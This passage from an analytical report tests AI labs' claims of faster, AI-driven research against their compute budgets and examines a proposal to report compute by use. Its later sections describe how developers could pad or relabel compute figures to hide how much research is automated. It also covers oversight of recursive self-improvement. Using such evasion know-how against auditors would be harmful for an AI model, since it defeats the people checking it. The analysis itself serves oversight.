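| First half of 2026, at an annual rate | About $475 million | 40% |

Based on the 2026 accounts, MiniMax could pay for its 200 researchers to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do, even at full API prices. This would take 40% of the research compute budget, which would be a strange way to spend it. An outsider who tested a 2026 claim against the $141 million would have wrongly rejected it.

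The result can still depend on price for Z.ai, which has more staff. It had 981 permanent employees in June 2026 and spent about $317 million on research and development in the first half of the year. If compute was again about four fifths of that, Z.ai was spending roughly $510 million a year on research compute. If it had 500 researchers, which is also a guess, inference at $3,800 a day each would cost $475 million a year. That would leave too little to train the several GLM models it released over the year. At a tenth of the price, inference would cost $48 million, or 9% of research compute spending.

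Z.ai's accounts are harder to compare from year to year. In 2024 it mostly leased computing equipment and recorded the cost as capital expenditure, but in 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service. This switch may explain part of the 45% rise in its research expenses in 2025, from RMB2.2 billion to RMB3.2 billion.

### Computing that the accounts may miss

A failed check could also mean that the researchers' agents ran on computing outside the research budget. The most obvious place to look is the cost of serving customers. MiniMax records inference for its products under cost of sales and training under research, but it shifts computing between the two as needed, and neither budget separately lists the agents its staff use. From October 2024 to September 2025, inference for products cost about $46 million. Adding all of it to the $180 million research bill gives about $225 million, enough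 to cover the $190 million. A generous test should include this money, even though most of it was clearly spent on serving customers.

Researchers may also use agents from other companies, such as Claude Code or Codex. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent only about $3 million on research costs other than cloud services and staff, and that included travel. At $600 a day, $3 million would pay for about 5,000 researcher-days, but 200 researchers work about 37,500 researcher-days in nine months. At API prices, MiniMax could therefore have bought only a small part of OpenAI-style use from other companies, unless it recorded that spending under cloud services. Subscriptions would provide more use for the same money.

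Free or discounted capacity would have a similar effect. A cloud company might offer credits to win a fast-growing customer, and the developer's accounts would then understate how much computing it used. MiniMax buys cloud services from Alibaba Cloud, which counts as a connected party under Hong Kong's listing rules. In August 2026, the two companies agreed to change the yearly limits on these purchases, according to *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). The limits apply to spending, so they don't show how many chips MiniMax uses.

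The newest accounts are also out of date. In July 2026, two weeks after those accounts closed, MiniMax raised about $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, more than four times its annual rate of research compute spending. Z.ai reports that its cost of producing a token fell by 80% between the start of the year and the summer, so the same budget would pay for five times as many tokens as in January.

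## Google DeepMind: heavy AI use without a measured speedup

The calculations so far have started from a claimed speedup and worked out the inference it would need. But a company whose agents do a huge amount of work is not necessarily making much faster progress. AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, yet in October 2026 Google found no significant speedup in its AI research as a whole.

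### What Google measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first of the Gemini 4 models, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also concludes that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. These findings are consistent because a lab can do one step much faster without finishing its models any sooner.

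Google judged the pace of progress using an internal index of its models' capabilities. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate. If AI had sped up the research as a whole, the index should have started to climb faster. Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing and organisational investment. That score could also be the start of an acceleration, but it would take several more models to tell.

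AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91% and the 88% describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of those changes involved heavy AI use and still needed repeated human help.

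The 88% is a share of changes, so it can't be converted into hours saved. A change where an engineer corrected the agent twice falls in the same category as one the engineer half wrote.

By May, Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of its code, a share similar to Google's, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. Google had no measured acceleration. The comparison is loose because the companies use different indexes, and because Google assessed itself while METR is an outside group. Google's report has headings for independent testing of biological, cyber and manipulation risks, but none for AI research.

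### The chief's account

In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August, attributed the lab's recent jump in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). Ten days earlier, he had said on the lab's own podcast that agents already control part of the computing for the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu considered a complete self-improvement cycle that needs no people still far off.

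This can be consistent with a steady pace, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. For example, the index might have always risen by 10 points a year, but the staff alone would now manage only 7 because the easy ideas are gone and some of the best researchers have left. AI could be supplying the other 3, and the trend line would still show only the total of 10.

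There is some reason to think the human part weakened. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes a year of delayed models and prominent departures at the lab. Morris lists Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals among the veteran researchers who left Google after a summer reorganisation. Kavukcuoglu maintains that the departures haven't affected the lab's work.

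Timing could also reconcile the two statements. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu said that nothing had changed overnight and that the lab had made the right bets six or seven months earlier. That was around April or May, and in April only 44% of code changes were heavily AI-made. The October index therefore reflects much research done before AI use reached September's level. A speedup that began over the summer might show up only in later models.

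The faster releases are weak evidence for or against a research speedup. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Morris describes them as versions tuned for different balances of speed and deeper research, so one research effort could have produced all four.

The accounts conflict on what caused the most recent gains. The safety report attributes Argon's score to computing and organisational investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributes the lab's recent jump to self-improvement. Both could be partly right if agents helped the lab use its extra computing well. But Radar Digital notes that Google did not disclose what share of its computing agents control or how much of the improvement came from automated research.

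The report deserves more weight on the question of pace because it rests on a measurement, though an incomplete one. But a developer has a reason not to find acceleration, since disclosing it in a safety report could bring calls for stricter precautions. Kavukcuoglu had the opposite incentive. A month before the interview, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year, according to Morris.

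### What Google's token total leaves out

Google processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. This company-wide total includes tokens used for Google's products and its customers' requests, as well as any its researchers used. It also predates most of the growth in research agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending rose more than 40-fold between late March and mid-August 2026.

Even a very heavy research user could be invisible in such a total. Suppose 1,000 Google researchers had used agents in July 2025 as heavily as OpenAI's did in August 2026, going by the log-normal estimate:

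```
all tokens:     1,300–2,700 trillion a year = 110–225 trillion a month = 11–23% of 980 trillion
output tokens:  4.7 trillion a year         = 0.4 trillion a month     = 0.04% of 980 trillion
```

Which line applies depends on whether the total includes text that agents reread from a cache. If it includes only output, research use could grow 25-fold and still be 1% of the total. If it includes everything, research would be a noticeable share, but a new AI feature in a popular product could easily change the total by the same amount.

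The total may omit some research use. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How token use can outgrow research

Even if Google published its researchers' token use and it was very high, their research might still have sped up very little, for several reasons.

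One is that agents help much more with some tasks than with others. Across Google, the share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder. Agents and developers finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. But if such work takes up 20% of a research project, doing it six times faster makes the whole project only 1.2 times as fast, and doing it instantly would make the project 1.25 times as fast.

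Agents also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on Google's open-source toolkit for building agents. The run cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the toolkit load 21% faster from a cold start. The team was testing a new model for its launch and might never have given the job to an engineer. If a lab's agents double the number of tasks it completes, but the extra tasks are worth a tenth as much as the old ones, its useful output rises by only 10%. Anthropic worded its March poll to exclude this effect.

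Weale and colleagues shipped two of the optimisations from the overnight run and rejected four in review. If each optimisation used about the same number of tokens, the run used three times as many as the shipped changes needed. People also had to review all six.

That review time can limit how much agents get done. An engineer who has six hours a day for agents' work and spends half an hour guiding and checking each change can finish 12 changes a day, no matter how many agents are running. If 12% of changes needed no attention at all, which is the most generous reading of Google's 88%, the total would rise to just under 14. Running more agents beyond that point would use more tokens and lengthen the review queue.

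Experiments can hold research back in the same way. Kavukcuoglu's job includes helping to settle disputes over scarce resources, particularly TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. If a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and agents raise the number of proposals from 150 to 1,000, the lab will still run 100. Its research improves only if the best 100 of 1,000 proposals are better than the best 100 of 150, and someone can pick them out in advance.

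Agents can also use tokens while they wait. An agent that checks on a training run every five minutes makes 288 calls a day. At the size of the median *TraceLab* call and the Claude Sonnet prices used earlier, this would cost about $12 a day if the session stayed in the cache between checks, and $104 if the agent had to reread it at full price each time. The checks wouldn't make the training run finish sooner, but they might save a lot of chip time by catching a fault early.

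Finally, a company can encourage its staff to use more tokens than they need. TokenFeed's *Google forms elite team to catch up to the AI* reports that Google tracks use of its internal coding tool, Jetski, and ranks teams by adoption. The ranking gives teams some reason to use the tool even for jobs that would be quicker by hand. It encourages extra use more strongly than OpenAI's lack of a usage limit, which doesn't reward waste. There is no public estimate of how much either policy adds to token use.

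### What a large bill is evidence of

Heavy internal inference use is good evidence that a company's staff rely on agents and that the company has chips to spare for them, but it is much weaker evidence of a speedup. IFP, a US think tank, draws a similar distinction in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It concluded that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that how much this will accelerate AI capabilities is less well understood. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 staff at leading AI developers asked the US government to prepare, in coordination with other countries, a way to control the pace of automated AI research.

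*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes the same split among observers. Some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign of rapid acceleration to come, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A large token bill wouldn't show which group is right, since both would expect one.

Companies probably don't spend billions of dollars on agents that achieve nothing, at least over a few years, though use has grown so fast that managers may not yet know what they are getting for the money. But a small productivity gain would justify the bill. If Google had 5,000 researchers, which is only a guess, and each used $3,800 of inference a day at API prices, the yearly bill would be about $4.8 billion. That is 2.3% of the $205 billion that Alphabet plans to spend on AI this year, so the agents would pay for themselves if they made the rest of that spending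 about 2.4% more productive. If only a quarter of the $205 billion supported research, they would need to make that quarter about 9% more productive.

A speedup of 2% or 9% would be very hard to see in a capability index. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic was many times larger than either figure. Google could therefore have good reason to spend billions of dollars a year on research agents and still correctly report no significant acceleration.

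## A proposal to report compute by use

Outsiders have to guess how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google devote to their own research agents, but each company could look up its own figure. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that developers track this figure and that governments set up confidential ways to collect it. The figure is part of one of their 14 metrics, which cover how much AI research is now done by AI and how well people can still oversee it.

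### The two computing metrics

Metric 12 divides all the arithmetic a developer's chips perform among seven uses. Three are stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a large body of text; in mid-training, it continues with more carefully selected material; and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. The other four uses are evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment (serving customers).

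Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference. They suggest comparing internal inference with external inference, because a growing company needs more of both. If a developer doubles its staff and its customers, both kinds of inference should roughly double, leaving their ratio unchanged. If its researchers hand more of their work to agents, the ratio of internal to external inference should rise. Factors other than automation also affect the ratio. It would rise if customers left, and market conditions and investors' demands influence how many chips a developer reserves for serving customers.

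Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Developers already track their computing closely to control costs, and a large pre-training run takes months of planning and its own reserved hardware. Developers still need a way to sort the rest of their computing by use. Chan and colleagues propose one classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents. OpenAI has since sorted its agents' tokens by research task, which is similar to the second proposal.

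Metric 13 is capital's share of research spending:

```
capital share = research compute cost ÷ (compute + labour + other research costs) × 100
```

The share of research spending that goes to compute should rise as AI takes over work from people. It is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts, and tax definitions of research help make companies comparable. But larger training runs, more expensive chips and waste also raise it. MiniMax spent about four fifths of its 2025 research budget on compute, before it made its claims about M2.7. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the two metrics together, so that outsiders can see whether extra spending went to training or inference.

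Metric 12 counts operations, which understates agents' use of chips because agents leave much of a chip's arithmetic hardware idle. Suppose a chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in training and 10% when running agents. An hour of agent work would then count for a quarter as much as an hour of training, although both occupy the chip for an hour. Counting chip-hours instead would give them equal weight.

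### An invented table for a claimed doubling

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose a developer of about that size says its pace of progress has doubled since the year before, and publishes the average number of H100-equivalents it devoted to each use.

| Use | Year before | Year of the claim | Growth |
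|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 150,000 | 200,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Mid-training | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Post-training | 70,000 | 170,000 | 2.4-fold |
| Evaluation | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3-fold |
| Experiments | 120,000 | 200,000 | 1.7-fold |
| Internal inference | 100 | 6,000 | 60-fold |
| External deployment | 219,900 | 354,000 | 1.6-fold |
| Total | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.7-fold |

Internal inference grew from 0.05% of external deployment to 1.7%, so company growth can't explain the increase. The capital share, meaning computing's share of research spending, would barely change. If the developer pays $2.50 per chip-hour and has 2,000 researchers who cost $1.2 million a year each, that share is 85.5% with research agents and 85.4% without them.

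The check now needs the computing that the claim implies. Assume, as before, that a GB300 chip equals two and a half H100s and runs one to five agents on a leading model. For 2,000 researchers working 250 days a year, the steps are:

```
agents running on average = 2,000 × agent-hours per researcher-day × 250 ÷ 8,760
H100-equivalents          = agents ÷ (1 to 5) × 2.5
```

| Labour that the doubling takes | Agent-hours per researcher-day | H100-equivalents needed | Result against 6,000 |
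|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 24 | 700–3,400 | Possible |
| 10 times | 72 | 2,100–10,300 | Undecided |
| 39 times | 304 | 8,700–43,400 | Impossible |

Without the published table, an outsider would have to assume that all 1 million H100-equivalents could be running agents. Every row would then pass the check, which could rule out only claims of more than 35,000 agent-hours per researcher-day. With the table, that limit falls to about 210 agent-hours.

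Reporting compute by use removes several of the worst uncertainties. An outsider can find out how many chips the agents occupy without multiplying a guessed headcount by a guessed daily bill, choosing between API prices and production costs, or guessing how many tokens a chip handles per second. For the invented company with 100 researchers, those guesses produced a 600-fold range in the number of chips. An outsider still needs the headcount to convert agents into a multiple of human labour, but headcount was not the main source of uncertainty, and Chan and colleagues have a separate metric for it.

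The table can't show how much research the 6,000 H100-equivalents produced or how added labour affects the pace of research. "Impossible" in the last row therefore applies only to a developer that would need 39 times the labour to double its pace.

The row for experiments does narrow that question, though. Suppose earlier tables show that this developer's experiment compute had been growing by a third each year. It would then have reached 160,000 H100-equivalents anyway, and the actual 200,000 is 1.25 times the trend. If labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could double the pace on the old trend. With 1.25 times the experiment compute, five times the labour is enough:

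```
pace = 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/1.25) = 2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 2
```

That takes 900 to 4,600 H100-equivalents of agents, which the developer has. If experiment compute had stayed at 120,000, it would have been 0.75 times the trend, and the highest possible pace would have been 1.5. At that elasticity, the developer could not have doubled its pace however many agents it ran. The number of chips available for experiments can therefore matter more to a claim about pace than the number running agents.

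### Jobs that fit two categories

The proposal depends on developers classifying their compute use the same way, and much of that use doesn't fit clearly into one category. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem. This is technically inference, but its purpose is training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates inference during training from inference at deployment for this reason. In the invented table, if half of post-training compute went to generating attempts, it would total 85,000 H100-equivalents, 14 times the amount listed for internal inference. A developer that counted those attempts as internal inference would seem to be running a huge number of agents.

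An agent that launches a training run uses internal inference and experiment compute at the same time. The two are easy to separate if the cluster records them as separate jobs. But an agent can also call a model inside its experiment, for example to grade the results, and those tokens could be counted under either row.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. When a developer's agents write practice problems for the next model, the work could count as internal inference, pre-training or post-training, or as an experiment if the developer throws the problems away. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes a related gap in existing rules. The standard method of counting compute adds up pre-training and post-training, but often leaves out synthetic data and the models that score answers, even though both can use a lot of compute.

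Automated evaluation has the same problem. A developer that uses one model to test another for a week could record the compute as evaluation, or as internal inference because an agent is doing a job that a human tester used to do. Some agent use might not appear in the table, such as Google DeepMind staff's Claude Code sessions, which run on Anthropic's compute.

Developers could partly remedy this by recording, for each job, whether the chips were training a model or running one, and what the work was for. Reinforcement learning attempts would then appear under "running a model, for post-training", and anyone who preferred a different definition could move them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent categories could make companies impossible to compare. But a developer that kept its own definitions fixed would still produce a usable trend.

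### Padding and relabelling

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their work is automated. A developer about to sell shares might want investors to believe that agents do most of its work. One near a safety threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress, might prefer to report little automation. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation "for fear of government intervention".

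An analyst can catch crude padding with arithmetic. If the invented developer reported 100,000 H100-equivalents used for external deployment as running research agents, it would seem to serve the same customers with 28% fewer chips, and an analyst could compare that with its revenue and its competitors' costs. If it reported chips that don't exist, the total would exceed what its power and spending allow only if it added a great many. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's fleet extends about a quarter above and below the estimate, so a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could report 200,000 that don't exist and stay within a similar margin of error.

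Other kinds of padding would go undetected. The developer could move its 85,000 H100-equivalents of reinforcement learning attempts into internal inference without changing the total. It could also run thousands of agents on pointless tasks. Every number in the table would still be true, because the chips would be in use and the electricity bill would match the reported compute.

Understatement is even easier to hide, because internal inference is such a small part of total compute. Suppose the developer relabels 5,000 of its 6,000 H100-equivalents of internal inference as experiments. Reported internal inference falls by 83%, but reported experiments rise by only 2.5%, which nobody outside the developer would notice. Relabeling them as evaluation would be a little riskier, since reported evaluation would grow by a sixth, but the developer could say that it had tested its models more.

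The best chance of catching a false figure is a conflict with something else the developer has published. If it reports only 1,000 H100-equivalents of internal inference but tells investors that its 2,000 researchers each use ten agent-workdays a day, those agents would need at least 2,300 H100-equivalents, even at five agents per GB300. One of the two statements must be wrong, unless the agents run on small models. Reporting tokens and agent-hours alongside chips would therefore make the table harder to fake.

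Developers can reassign compute quickly. After the August restrictions on Astra, OpenAI moved a large part of its reinforcement learning compute to other models within a week. A developer that reported its chips' use on only one day each quarter could rearrange its work for that day. Reporting average use over the whole period would prevent this.

Arithmetic can't replace an auditor who reads the job records. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure without audits to a law requiring Walmart to publish its income without anyone checking the figure. An auditor could draw a random sample of jobs, check what each was for and recalculate the rows, without seeing every experiment.

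### Support for disclosure, and its terms

OpenAI is the most prominent supporter of compulsory reporting. In September it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress" towards recursive self-improvement. Under the terms proposed in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, developers would publish reports on how they track this progress, and could redact trade secrets. They would also share "appropriate" measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

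OpenAI leaves it to CAISI to develop the measurements and doesn't commit to publishing compute by use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties the plan lists, including comparable transparency reports, are actually sequential steps with unstated prerequisites. A compute table would first need an agreed set of categories.

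IFP wants developers to publish a more specific breakdown of their actual compute use, divided among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research outside training and commercial inference. It would also like to know how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, which metric 12 does not distinguish. But IFP is more cautious about the law and advises against making any of this reporting compulsory. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how models should behave.

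No US law in force requires a compute table. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to IFP, the California and New York laws require no disclosures specific to automated research. The federal government used emergency powers to collect information from AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which is a different quantity.

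Congress is considering several proposals. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two further proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act, all of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI asked for this. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who could in principle examine compute records.

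The proposal closest to metric 12 is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified figures for how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also limit the share of computing that developers may use for recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Legislators won't begin serious work on the bill until January.

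Three categories are too few to test a claim about research agents. If the hypothetical developer counted evaluation as risk mitigation and put its training, experiments and agents under research and development, the research share would be 62% in both years, hiding the 60-fold growth in internal inference. A separate line for internal inference would show that growth, with little extra work for a developer that already has to sort its computing every month.

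Limits also give developers a stronger reason to relabel than reporting alone does. A developer could get under a cap on research's share of compute by describing experiments as risk mitigation, or by adding chips for customers without cutting its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill but reports that one OpenAI employee, Roon, has mixed feelings about it because of the caps on shares of compute. A companion bill, AB 1, would place evaluators inside the companies, where they would be better able than outsiders to spot relabelling.

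### Cost and secrecy

Cost is the weaker objection. Developers already have the raw records, and OpenAI has shown that a company can classify its agents' work at scale. Most of the expense would come from agreeing on definitions and paying auditors to apply them, but even $10 million a year would be less than 0.1% of what the invented developer spends on research computing.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection. Chan and colleagues worry that metric 12 would reveal a developer's resources and how productively it uses them. A competitor that saw post-training more than double while pre-training grew by a third would learn where the developer expects its next gains to come from. IFP replies that the leading US and Chinese companies probably know most of the general science already, and that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial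 harm. It also points out that openness used to be normal, as when OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training details in 2020. IFP would still protect details of new breakthroughs that foreign competitors don't have.

Chan and colleagues list metrics 12 and 13 among the best candidates for confidential reporting to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Those totals would show whether AI research is becoming more automated overall, but they couldn't confirm or refute one company's claim. They would also offer little secrecy if only a few companies contributed, because each could subtract its own figures from the total.

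A developer could instead publish only the ratio of internal inference to external deployment. This would reveal nothing about how it trains its models but would still be useful. In the invented case, a ratio of 1.7% means that at most 17,000 of the 1 million H100-equivalents could have been running research agents, even if the developer trained nothing all year.
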